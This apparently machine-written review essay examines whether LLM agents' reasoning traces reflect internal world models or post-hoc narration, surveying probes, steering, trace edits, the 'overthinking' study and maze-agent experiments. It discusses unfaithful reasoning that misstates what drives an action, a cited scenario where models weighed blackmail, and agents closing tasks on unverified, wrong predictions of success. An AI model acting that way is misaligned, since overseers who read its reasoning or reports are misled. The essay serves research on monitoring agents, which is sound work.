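# Whether Long Reasoning Traces in LLM Agents Reflect Internal World Models or Post-Hoc Narration

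## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program trained to continue text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop, in which it writes text, issues a command to software and reads the result. Many agents write long passages of reasoning before they act, and sometimes they write one and then take no action. Researchers disagree about what that text is. Some read it as a simulation, in which the agent tries an action on an internal model of its environment instead of in the environment itself. Others read it as filler, or as the justification of a choice the model had already made. The answer matters to people who monitor agents by reading their reasoning, because a justification that comes after the choice may be of little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

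### One turn of the loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a model and a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Each cycle has four parts. First, the model receives an observation in its prompt, such as a user's request, the contents of a file or an error message. It then writes a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought. Next, it writes a tool call, a structured command that the harness executes. Finally, the result becomes the next observation. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives a small example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model reasons, calls a weather tool, receives "20°C, sunny" and writes its reply.

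The trace is ordinary text. Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that a model learns during training to write its working into a scratchpad before the final answer. In gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, a special marker opens the scratchpad, and a parser routes the text after it into a separate stream.

A log lists these parts in order, so reasoning without action is easy to spot. A long trace is followed by a message to the user or the command that closes the task, with no other tool call in between. In a less obvious form, the trace discusses one action, such as running a test, but the tool call carries out another. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "premature disengagement" for cases where an agent ends a task based on its own predictions. The log shows that the agent did not check them, but it does not show why.

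### World models in activations and in text

A world model is a representation from which one can predict the results of actions in an environment. Forward simulation uses a world model to predict the state that would follow if an agent took a given action in the present state. State tracking works out the present state from the history of events. An agent that has moved a file three times needs state tracking to know where the file is now, and forward simulation to predict what would break if it moved the file again. Forward simulation usually depends on state tracking, because a prediction that starts from the wrong state tends to be wrong.

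A world model can sit in a network's activations, the internal numerical states that it computes at each token (a word or piece of a word). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this idea a testable form. Let w be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into input for the network, and f₁ the first part of the network's computation, so that f₁(α(w)) stands for the activations at some layer. The network contains a world model if a simple function g, typically a linear one, recovers from those activations a simplified description φ(w) of the world:

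g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the description is the robot's position on a floor plan. The function g has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the position itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. They add that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute the description directly from the input. Good performance alone is not enough. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and few people would say it has a model of the game.

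These criteria cover only the present state. Li and his co-authors leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can meet every criterion and still be unable to simulate anything.

The same term also covers predictions in words. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that takes a system prompt c, the observations o and the actions a so far, and writes out the next observation:

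ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ)

In a terminal, for instance, the model writes what a command would print, and training compares this with the actual output. *World Models* (2026), a survey, classes such systems as language-only world models and lists inspectable predicted states as an advantage. But reading these predictions does not show what state the network represents internally. A network may write a correct prediction because it has seen many similar outputs, much as the lookup table would. It may also hold an accurate state in its activations and write something else.

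### Three questions, and an invented case

The dispute conflates three questions: whether the model represents its environment, whether the trace states what that representation predicts, and whether the action depends on the trace.

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that rounds prices, because one of its tests fails. The test passes in 2.675 and expects 2.68, but the function cuts off everything after the second decimal and returns 2.67. The agent replaces the cut-off with Python's built-in rounding, then writes 600 words predicting the test's result. It goes through the call line by line, states that rounding 2.675 to two places gives 2.68, and concludes that the test would pass. It closes the task without running the test. The test would have failed with the same error as before, because the computer stores 2.675 as a binary fraction slightly below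 that value, and Python rounds it to 2.67.

Suppose researchers looked inside this agent and found that its activations carry the information "this test will fail" while its trace predicts a pass. The model would then represent the outcome correctly, but the trace would misstate it. If the agent ran the test once the researchers deleted the trace, then the mistaken text would have led it to close the task without running the test, and the correct information in its activations would not have affected that decision.

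Suppose the repair had been correct. The activations might hold the right outcome and the trace might state it exactly, yet the trace might have no effect on the action. The agent might still close the task with all 600 words removed, because it closes tasks after an edit anyway. Alternatively, the activations might hold no outcome before the trace begins, and the model might work it out in the trace, using each line to produce the next. The action would then depend heavily on the trace, even though a search of the earlier activations would find no outcome. Evidence on one of the questions therefore does not settle the other two.

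### What each reading predicts

There are five possible explanations for the 600 words. On the simulation reading, the agent closed the task because it had predicted a pass. On the state-tracking reading, the useful part of the text kept track of the present state, such as which edit the file now contains and what is left to do. On the early-decision reading, the model had settled on closing before the first word, and the text is performative reasoning, which reads as deliberation but comes after the model has internally settled on its answer. On the padding reading, the text could be removed without changing later actions or results. On the unfaithful-explanation reading, the agent closed the task because of something the trace omits, perhaps a line in the prompt about a limit on tool calls. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace describes what actually produced the action. Post-hoc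 narration is a looser term for any text that describes or justifies a choice without having caused it.

Researchers can delete the trace and make the model act immediately, replace it with another trace, cut it short, or run the test and compare the output with the prediction. The readings lead us to expect different results.

| Reading | Trace deleted | Trace swapped | Trace shortened | Checked against the real output |
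|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Worse choices where the outcome is hard to foresee | A trace that predicts failure keeps the agent working | Action changes if the cut comes before the predicted outcome | Predictions beat guessing, and wrong ones go with wrong actions |
| State tracking | More errors, mostly where the state has changed since the agent last saw it | Agent acts on the state described in the new text | Action changes if the cut removes the latest update | Claims about the present hold up; forecasts may not |
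| Early decision | Same action | Same action, unless the new text overrides the choice | Same action from the first words on | Accuracy has no bearing on the action |
| Padding | Same action and same result | Neutral filler changes nothing | No change | No expectation either way |
| Unfaithful explanation | Action may change | A new stated reason matters little; removing the hidden cause matters | Action may shift gradually | A correct prediction may still not be the reason |

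Swaps are the hardest of these results to interpret. If a model decides early, its own trace may have no effect on the decision, yet a substituted trace that contradicts the decision may still change it. A successful swap therefore shows that a trace can affect the decision, but not whether the original trace did.

Some of the readings also overlap. A trace that plays no part in the present action may help several turns later, so Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, distinguish three kinds of text: text that computes something for the next action, text that leaves notes for later decisions, and text that describes a decision without causing it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Branches* that a trace can affect behaviour without explaining it, so unfaithful text can still influence what an agent does.

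### What probes, steering and edits can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For the invented agent, they would collect activations from many runs, label each run by whether the test later passed, fit the probe on some of the runs and try it on the rest. Researchers often repeat this with random labels, because a probe that learns those equally well has shown only its own capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats high probe accuracy as evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak to read it.

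Researchers often report probe results as an AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen run in which the test failed a higher score than a randomly chosen run in which it passed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every failing run scores higher than every passing run. The AUROC does not show how many false alarms a monitor would raise at a given threshold, or whether the model itself ever uses what the classifier found.

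In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, an agent manages files that may be locked. Background events flip the locks, and the agent must not move or delete a locked file. With no reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempted moves and deletions hit a locked file. When the researchers placed a correct table of every lock directly before the command, the model's answers to direct questions about the locks reached an AUROC of 1.0, yet 32% of its attempts still hit a locked file. After the model's own reasoning, the figure was 6%. Correct information in the prompt, which the model could report without error, was not enough to make its commands consistently safe.

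A model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness and split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features. They then deleted small groups of features while the model judged statements true or false. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the group. Deleting equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random groups flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in vision models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some activations, but replacing those activations changed the model's answer.

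Activation steering changes a model's activations rather than only reading them. Researchers add a vector to the activations (h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength) and see whether behaviour changes. They often find v by subtracting the average activations of one kind of run from those of another, for example runs without a tool call from runs with one. If adding v made the invented agent run its test, that direction could influence the choice. Barez and colleagues treat such a result as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, since the added vector may act on several features at once or trigger computations that the model does not normally use. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also shows mathematically that, at a single layer, infinitely many different vectors have equivalent effects on behaviour, so successful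 steering does not identify the representation the model relies on.

Editing the trace is the most direct way to test whether the action depends on it, but a careless edit can hide a real effect. Macar and colleagues changed single sentences in the traces of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces mostly had effects near zero. When the researchers instead let the model rewrite from the same point and kept a version with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, in some cases ending the blackmail. A null result from an inserted sentence may therefore mean only that the model ignored or overwrote text that did not fit. Deletion is also unreliable, because models often bring a missing idea back a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues count how many rounds of rewriting it takes before the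 idea stops returning. Deleting a whole trace also removes the computation the model performs while writing it, so Mouseli and Moayedi include a control with meaningless filler of the same length.

### Hidden traces

Most of these methods need access that is unavailable for many commercial models. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and on recent models they receive an empty field unless they ask for it. They can't swap in different reasoning either, because if they put new text in the empty field and send it back, the server ignores it and restores the original from an encrypted copy. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, that company also withholds the raw text and supplies summaries on request. Cuadron and colleagues had to judge OpenAI's o1 by its actions because its logs lacked the reasoning.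 A summary is a poor substitute in any test of faithfulness, since a mismatch between it and the action may come from the summariser.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have neither restriction. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the full trace, which the company's hosted models do not provide. Researchers can also read and alter the models' activations. Most of the evidence on what traces do therefore comes from open-weight models, often small ones. Mouseli and Moayedi used two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Tiwari and colleagues used a Gemma model with 9 billion. Macar and colleagues used models as large as DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Outside researchers can rarely run the same tests on the strongest commercial agents.

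## Why thinking without acting was read as internal simulation

The simulation reading took its present form in a February 2025 study of coding agents that reasoned at length and did little. Cuadron and colleagues had nineteen language models try to fix real bugs in open-source software and collected 4,018 trajectories, which are logs of what an agent wrote, what it did and what response it received. (Their results section counts 3,908.) The agents that seemed to rely most on their own reasoning fixed the fewest bugs. The researchers concluded that these agents were simulating the software internally and trusting the simulation over the software itself. The trajectories show how the agents behaved, but several things other than simulation could have caused that behaviour.

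### The reasoning-action dilemma

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from twelve Python projects. An agent succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Some used reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, which their developers trained to write long traces before answering. Others used general-purpose models without that training, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

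On each turn, an agent can act and receive feedback, or it can reason about what an action would do. Cuadron and colleagues call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma because both options have drawbacks. Actions take time, and their output uses up the limited amount of text a model can hold. Reasoning builds on the model's existing assumptions about the code, so one false assumption can lead to others. An agent that balances the two would respond to a failing test by reasoning about the likely cause and then running the test. Cuadron and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback. They argue that more thinking time does not fix this, because the agent's world model remains just as incomplete.

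They describe three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent writes increasingly elaborate plans but carries out little of them, and the original error remains. In rogue actions, the agent responds to an error by issuing several commands in one turn, each of which assumes the previous one worked. In premature disengagement, the agent closes its task based on a predicted test result, as the agent with the rounding function did, or gives up because it expects to fail.

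Cuadron and colleagues trace all three behaviors to the agent's reliance on results it has only imagined. In their account, the agent that keeps planning explores these results, and the agent that quits early believes them. The agent that sends a batch of commands is "effectively substituting real environmental feedback with internal simulation".

### The overthinking score

To measure this tendency, they had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each trajectory and score it from 0 to 10. Agents that keep interacting with the environment score 0 to 3, those that plan heavily but still check score 4 to 7, and those that rely entirely on their reasoning score 8 to 10. In the judge prompt's worked examples, an agent that announces a fix and closes the task without applying it scores 10. An agent that applies the same failed fix three times, waiting for the error each time, scores 0 because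 it keeps interacting with the environment, even though it makes no progress.

Cuadron and colleagues meant to keep the word "overthinking" out of the prompt so that the judge would not apply its own definition, but the answer format at the end of the prompt includes an "overthinking_score". The judge had no information about whether the agent's repair had worked. Four experts scored 20 randomly selected trajectories by hand, about one per model, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's. This agreement suggests that the judge can recognise the behaviour the prompt describes, but a person reading the log cannot tell why an agent closed a task early.

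Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and the others 2.2. Cuadron and colleagues describe the reasoning models' scores as nearly three times higher, but the averages in their table differ by a factor of 1.6. Models with higher scores also solved fewer issues. In a linear fit, each extra point was associated with a drop in the share of issues solved of 7.9 percentage points among reasoning models (R² = 0.89, so the line accounts for 89% of the variation) and 15.9 among the others (R² = 0.84). Cuadron and colleagues suspect the second slope is steeper because models without reasoning training handle long chains of reasoning badly. It may also be steeper because that group's scores cover a narrower range while its share of solved issues varies by a similar amount.

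They then ran o1 at low reasoning effort two or three times on each issue and kept the attempt with the lowest score. With two attempts, this nearly matched the result of a single high-effort run and cost 57% as much.

| o1 configuration | Issues solved | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, one run | 29.1% | $1,400 | 2.43 |
| Low effort, one run | 21.0% | $400 | 2.77 |
| Low effort, lowest-scoring of two runs | 27.3% | $800 | – |
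| Low effort, lowest-scoring of three runs | 30.3% | $1,200 | – |
| High effort, native function calling | 47.7% | – | 1.05 |

These models and results are now out of date, though the argument about simulation persists. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites a result of about 60% for GPT-5 Mini, a small later model working with only a command line. The best agent examined in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) solved 79%.

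### From behaviour to simulation

The best evidence that the score captures something real is that, of two low-effort runs, the lower-scoring one succeeded more often. Both runs came from the same model working on the same issue, so neither a hard issue nor a weak model can explain the difference. Picking one of the two at random would have solved about 21% of the issues. But the judge read the whole trajectory, so it could see whether the agent had run any tests and whether the last command had ended in an error. Those facts help predict success whether or not the agent simulated anything.

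All the cost figures come from o1, whose reasoning is hidden. The paper's most practical result therefore depends on trajectories where the judge had to infer reliance on reasoning from the actions alone.

Much of the conclusion is also assumed in the prompt. The judge must decide whether the model "is preferring their internal reasoning chain over interacting with the environment", and the highest scores mean complete reliance on that chain. But an agent might stop early because it has lost track of the task, has garbled a command, or always closes a task after an edit. The scale has no category for these cases, so a judge that follows the prompt will count them as a preference for reasoning.

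Rogue actions don't fit the theory well, since an agent that issues five commands at once is acting too much. It may have predicted that the first four would work, or it may have had no representation of their results. Sending several actions together is not in itself a fault. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared the standard format, in which the model writes each tool call as structured data, with short scripts that combine several calls in one turn. The scripts did as well or better with 11 of the 14 models tested. A script differs from a blind batch of commands because it can use the result of one call in the next, but the comparison suggests that the right number of actions per turn depends on what the harness supports.

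Training a model to reason at length did not raise its overthinking score in two pairs of models that differ mainly in that training. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, and QwQ-32B scored 2.28 against 2.31 for Qwen2.5-32B. A gap did appear in a comparison that included smaller models, where the R1-Distill family averaged 6.7 and Qwen2.5, on which it is based, averaged 5.0. But Qwen2.5 has no reasoning training, and its average was still well above the 3.5 that reasoning models averaged overall. The smaller models scored higher in both families, so size may matter at least as much as training.

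The table shows that o1 had a slightly higher overthinking score at low reasoning effort than at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues report a 35% difference, although it is 14% when calculated from their averages. They conclude that more reasoning tokens can reduce overthinking. This makes it hard to treat a long trace as a sign that the agent is simulating instead of acting.

### Hard tasks and weak models

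Failure might cause overthinking, rather than overthinking causing failure. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that this happens in small models, which "appear to retreat to their internal reasoning chains" after repeated failures in the environment. An issue that is too hard for a model could produce both a high overthinking score and a failed repair. The selection of issues may also distort comparisons between models. The 4,018 trajectories average about 211 per model, so most models cannot have attempted all 500 issues, and some may have had harder ones than others.

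Hard issues lead to longer attempts and to more failures, which makes length look like a cause of failure. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found that three coding agents' failed attempts were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, but they did not control for difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção repeated the comparison on 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted every issue, and again found that each agent's failures were longer than its successes. But when they compared different agents on the same issue, the successful agents took more steps on average (44.0) than the unsuccessful ones (39.6).

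The comparison within issues has a weakness too, because better agents may take more steps on everything. It also counts steps, which are mostly actions, rather than words of reasoning. It therefore does not refute the link between overthinking and failure, but it shows that the link needs the same control for difficulty before anyone can treat it as causal.

Some of Mehtiyev and Assunção's other results support the practical advice to interact more. Agents tended to solve more issues if they waited longer before their first edit (a rank correlation of 0.68) or spent more of their steps on tests (0.50). But one agent spent only 0.1% of its steps on tests and still solved 78% of the issues. An agent that closes a task without checking may be careless, or it may be good enough that checking would rarely change the result.

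### Function calling as a rival explanation

With native function calling, a model writes tool calls in a format that its developer trained it to use, and the provider's software separates them from the rest of the text. Without native calling, the harness describes the tools in the prompt and searches the model's reply for commands. The OpenHands code that does this, *fn call converter*, adds an instruction to "ONLY reply in the following format with NO suffix". A model that keeps writing after its first command breaks this rule, and if it adds a second command, the log looks like a rogue action. A model may also describe a call without writing it in the required format, and the log then looks like analysis paralysis.

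Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at high effort with and without native function calling. Native calling raised the share of solved issues from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut the overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05. The model and the effort setting were the same, so more than half of o1's measured overthinking depended on the interface. Trouble with an unfamiliar format explains such a large change more easily than a general preference for simulation does, because it would produce both the odd behaviour and the failed repairs.

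They doubt that the interface explains the whole effect. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, native calling only raised o1's result on multi-turn tasks from 36% to 41%. The objection is reasonable, but the size of the effect may depend on how each harness words its instructions. Native calling might also make a model more inclined to act, because it has practised acting in that format. The lower score would then reflect a real drop in its reliance on reasoning. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

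*MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tools, provides a clearer case of a format problem that resembles simulation. It compared native tool calling with describing the tools in the prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 62.3 with native calling to 35.6 with prompt descriptions when the set of tools was small, and from 62.4 to 15.1 in a more complex setting. The model often invented the tools' responses, despite instructions not to. Someone who saw only the logs might well conclude that the model preferred an imagined environment to the real one. The paper attributes the problem to a mismatch between the prompt's format and the one the model had learned in training. Other models' scores barely changed with the small set of tools, so the problem depends on the model as well as the format.

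The interface may also have affected the 2025 comparison between reasoning models and models without reasoning training. Of the reasoning models Cuadron and colleagues list, only o1 supports native tool calling, whereas all three commercial models without reasoning training support it. The maintainers of SWE-bench now warn that results from agents that use tool calling are "not necessarily comparable" with results from agents that write their actions as text for software to extract.

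Training could also explain why a model thinks without acting, without any appeal to simulation. In a common method, a model attempts the same question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) points out that nothing in this method specifically encourages tool use. If every attempt with a tool call fails on a question, training does not reinforce calling the tool, even where it would have helped most. A model with this history may go straight from its reasoning to an answer because training rarely rewarded tool calls.

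### When thinking hurts

These objections weaken the inference from the 2025 trajectories, but agents may still sometimes reason themselves out of a useful action. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (January 2026), Żywot, Chen and colleagues describe cases where this seems to happen. In their system, an orchestrator plans the work and passes it to sub-agents that search the web, run code or read files. The researchers ran the same questions with the orchestrator's thinking switched on and off, using Qwen3-8B throughout, and looked for questions that the system got right only with thinking off.

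In one case, the orchestrator worked through a computation in its trace and gave a confident wrong answer, while the version without thinking ran code and got it right. In another, the question required a particular version of an online document, and the orchestrator reasoned that the document was inaccessible and returned a disclaimer without searching. In the third, the orchestrator did search, but only to confirm a strong belief it held about part of the question, while the version without thinking sent a neutral query and found the answer at once. Żywot and colleagues attribute all three to over-deliberation, in which the model rationalises internally instead of verifying externally.

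The inaccessible document case comes closest to what the simulation reading describes. The agent writes a prediction of an action's result in its trace and skips the action, and the prediction is wrong. The comparison with thinking switched off also suggests that thinking affected the action, which the 2025 trajectories could not show. In the computation case, the model did the tool's work itself. The failed search came from a mistaken belief about the subject, and the trace contained no prediction of what the search would return. All three are selected examples from one small model. Switching thinking on also changes more than whether a particular sentence is present, so the cases do not prove that the prediction stopped the agent from searching.

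Across whole benchmarks, thinking did far more good than harm. It raised the system's accuracy on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that need tools, from 12.7% to 23.0%, and cut the average number of tool calls per question across the benchmarks from 2.7 to 1.1. On competition mathematics, the calls fell to zero while accuracy rose from 20% to 55%. A scale that penalises reasoning without interaction would mark down the approach that worked on those problems. It would also have favoured one of the worst runs without thinking, in which the orchestrator called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row. With thinking on, the orchestrator detected that the tool was missing and found the answer with one web search.

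Other comparisons are also mixed. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) reports that requiring GPT-4.1 to think before each move lowered its score on retail customer service tasks from 63.5% to 52.5% but raised its score on airline tasks. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), thinking made three Qwen models worse at choosing the right tools. Some coding agents have the opposite problem and edit code that has no bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), more reasoning effort made no significant difference to this.

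Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tested a remedy for agents that stop too early, using a web-browsing agent built on Gemma 3 12B. The agent solved 23.8% of its tasks when it reasoned before acting and 14.8% when it did not. Making it "wait and think again" before an action changed the action only 15% of the time, and most of those changes just reordered subtasks. When the agent was asked to reconsider only after it had declared a task complete, it reversed that decision about 25% of the time, and its success rate rose to at least 28%. Spending the same computation on longer thinking raised the success rate by less than three percentage points.

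This supports the advice to act more, but it is weaker evidence that the agent had been simulating. In one example, the agent ended its task because the right address was visible on the page. When asked to check again, it noted that the task was to change the address, and changed it. The agent attributed its mistake to misreading the task and described no wrong prediction about what an action would do. Premature disengagement can therefore occur without forward simulation.

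### How later work used the idea

Later researchers often started from the simulation reading. *Thinking by Doing* (2025) contrasts agents that plan a whole route by "internal simulation" with agents that move and observe, and warns that planning this way can reinforce an agent's mistaken beliefs about the environment. *ProAct* (2026) treats the reasoning trace as an implicit model of how the environment changes. It uses the term "simulation drift" for errors that grow as the agent looks further ahead, and trains agents on the results of real searches to reduce them. This training may improve an agent even if its original traces were not simulations, so better performance would not confirm the simulation reading.

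The overthinking score has also been used on tasks where its original meaning doesn't apply. Ren, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *ADORA* to evaluate a training method for mathematical reasoning. On a set of competition problems, their model wrote longer answers than the baseline but received a lower overthinking score, 40.1 against 44.8. They took this as a sign that the additional reasoning was productive. But the score was designed to measure neglect of feedback from the environment, and these problems provide no such feedback because they have no files to inspect or tests to run.

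A more direct approach is to have the agent write down its predictions and compare them with what the environment returns. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for 1,590 decisions, using a planning program to evaluate each choice.

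## What an agent's internal states hold about its environment

To settle whether a reasoning trace reflects an internal simulation, researchers need evidence from inside the model as well as its written predictions. The best evidence would be activations that encode what an action would do. Researchers have found information about the environment inside several models, but most of it describes the current state, and only some experiments show that the model uses it.

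### A map decoded from a grid-world agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moves through small mazes. Each maze is a square grid with 7 to 15 cells per side. The prompt shows the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell for a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. On each turn the model reasons briefly and then moves up, down, left or right. A search algorithm computes the shortest route, which shows whether each move was optimal. The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

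To rebuild the map, they recorded activations just before the reasoning started and again just after it ended, before the model gave its move. They used the last three formatting tokens at each point, and their main results come from a middle layer before reasoning. A probe took the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classified that cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding outside the grid. Running the probe on every pair of coordinates produced a complete map.

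A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 76% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe classified 39% correctly. The nonlinear probe misses many walls and tends to mark several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal. On all except the largest grids, those cells are on average less than two steps from the true position.

### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

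The researchers then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the agent did. On average, 83% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map and 87% on the true grid. A separate agreement score, which they describe as the share of moves that are optimal on both, averages 84%. (That share can't be larger than the 83%, so they must have calculated it in some other way.)

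High agreement is weak evidence because the decoded map resembles the true grid, so a good move on one is usually good on the other. The agent's mistakes are more informative. Suppose the goal is directly above the agent, but the decoded map puts it to the right. If the agent moves right, the move is wrong on the true grid but correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues use "recovery" for the share of wrong moves that are correct on the decoded map, and it averages 58% across grid sizes. If the map's errors came only from a poor probe, there would be no reason to expect them to line up with the agent's errors. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

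The measure supports this more strongly on some grids than on others. In mazes without loops, only one move is optimal at each point, so a decoded map that pointed in a random direction would match about a quarter of the wrong moves. The actual figure was 37%, not much higher. In grids with few walls it was 88%, well above chance, although the agent made few mistakes there.

Another, simpler explanation for the high recovery figure is that the agent follows a crude rule, such as heading straight for the goal and ignoring walls, and never uses a map. Such an agent would make wrong moves near walls. Because the probe misses many walls, those moves would look correct on the decoded map, and recovery would be high.

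### Plans before and after reasoning

Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves from its activations at the start of a run, to test whether those activations contained a plan. It had to output all ten moves at once, because a decoder that predicts one move at a time can use its own earlier predictions. After two moves to the right, for example, a third is likely whatever the activations contain. A four-move prediction counted as correct only if all four moves matched the agent's actual moves. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

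| What the decoders recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a cell | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 40% | 54% |
| Next four moves, all correct | 13% | 9% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 6% | 3% |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift during reasoning from a broad representation of the grid and a longer plan to a focus on the next move. But the estimate of distance improved, so not all spatial information became harder to decode.

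The decoder also recovers the model's chosen move only 54% of the time, even though the model gives that move a probability close to 1 once the reasoning is over. A language model has access to its prompt and trace each time it produces a token, so it doesn't need to store everything at the tokens the researchers examined. The fall from 13% to 9% may reflect which tokens they chose. Routes through a grid also often repeat the same move, so rough information about the goal's location would be enough to beat random guessing by a wide margin, even if the model had not worked out a route.

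### Why a decoded map may not be a simulation

The prompt already contains the full map, and looking up a single symbol gives the contents of any cell. The decoded map therefore does not meet the condition that Li and colleagues set for a learned world model. The network did gather information from across the prompt into a few tokens, which takes some computation. But the map probe was not tested on what the grid would look like after a move the agent had not made, so its results do not show that the network predicts the effects of moves.

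A version of the task with hidden cells would have been a better test. The researchers tried one, but GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly. The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether these mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

A nonlinear probe may also combine separate pieces of information into a map that the model never assembles. The gap between 70% and 39% is limited evidence for this worry, and for the nonlinear encoding of the grid that Arghal and colleagues infer from it, because the linear probe would have done badly even if the activations encoded every cell in a simple linear form. That probe received the activations and the coordinates as one list of numbers, and a linear function can only add up their separate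 contributions. For a given grid, the activations contribute the same amount to every cell's score, so the probe has almost no way to place the goal in one spot on one grid and a different spot on the next.

Finally, nobody changed the decoded map to see whether the agent's moves changed with it. A model can have correct information and not act on it, as when the file-managing agent tried to move files it could report as locked. The study shows that representations and behaviour are correlated and leaves causal links to future work.

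### What intervention added in Othello

The best-known experiment of that kind dates from 2022, when a group that included Li, Viégas and Wattenberg trained a small GPT model to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. The model saw only lists of moves, never a board, so the objection about a retained input is much weaker here. Probes could still read the state of the board from the model's activations, and Neel Nanda and others later showed that linear probes were enough.

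The researchers then edited the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. The representation therefore influenced the predictions and was more than a by-product of training. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that careful follow-up work found the model also relying on "a variety of brittle heuristics", so a world model can be just one of several influences on a network's output.

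### Good predictions from a poor map

Accurate predictions do not establish that a world model exists. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 cells high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

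Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of turns such as "north, east, north". Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and a model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection with the same destination, as a model with a coherent map should. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 out of 1, and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 50%, it fell to zero.

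Language models had a similar problem with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each, and it scored 0.21 on the test of this consistency.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi models were far from recovering the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and found otherwise. The taxi's current intersection could be identified from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Given the activations and a legal move, linear probes also identified the next intersection correctly 89% of the time, so the activations contain information about the streets and the results of actions as well as the present state.

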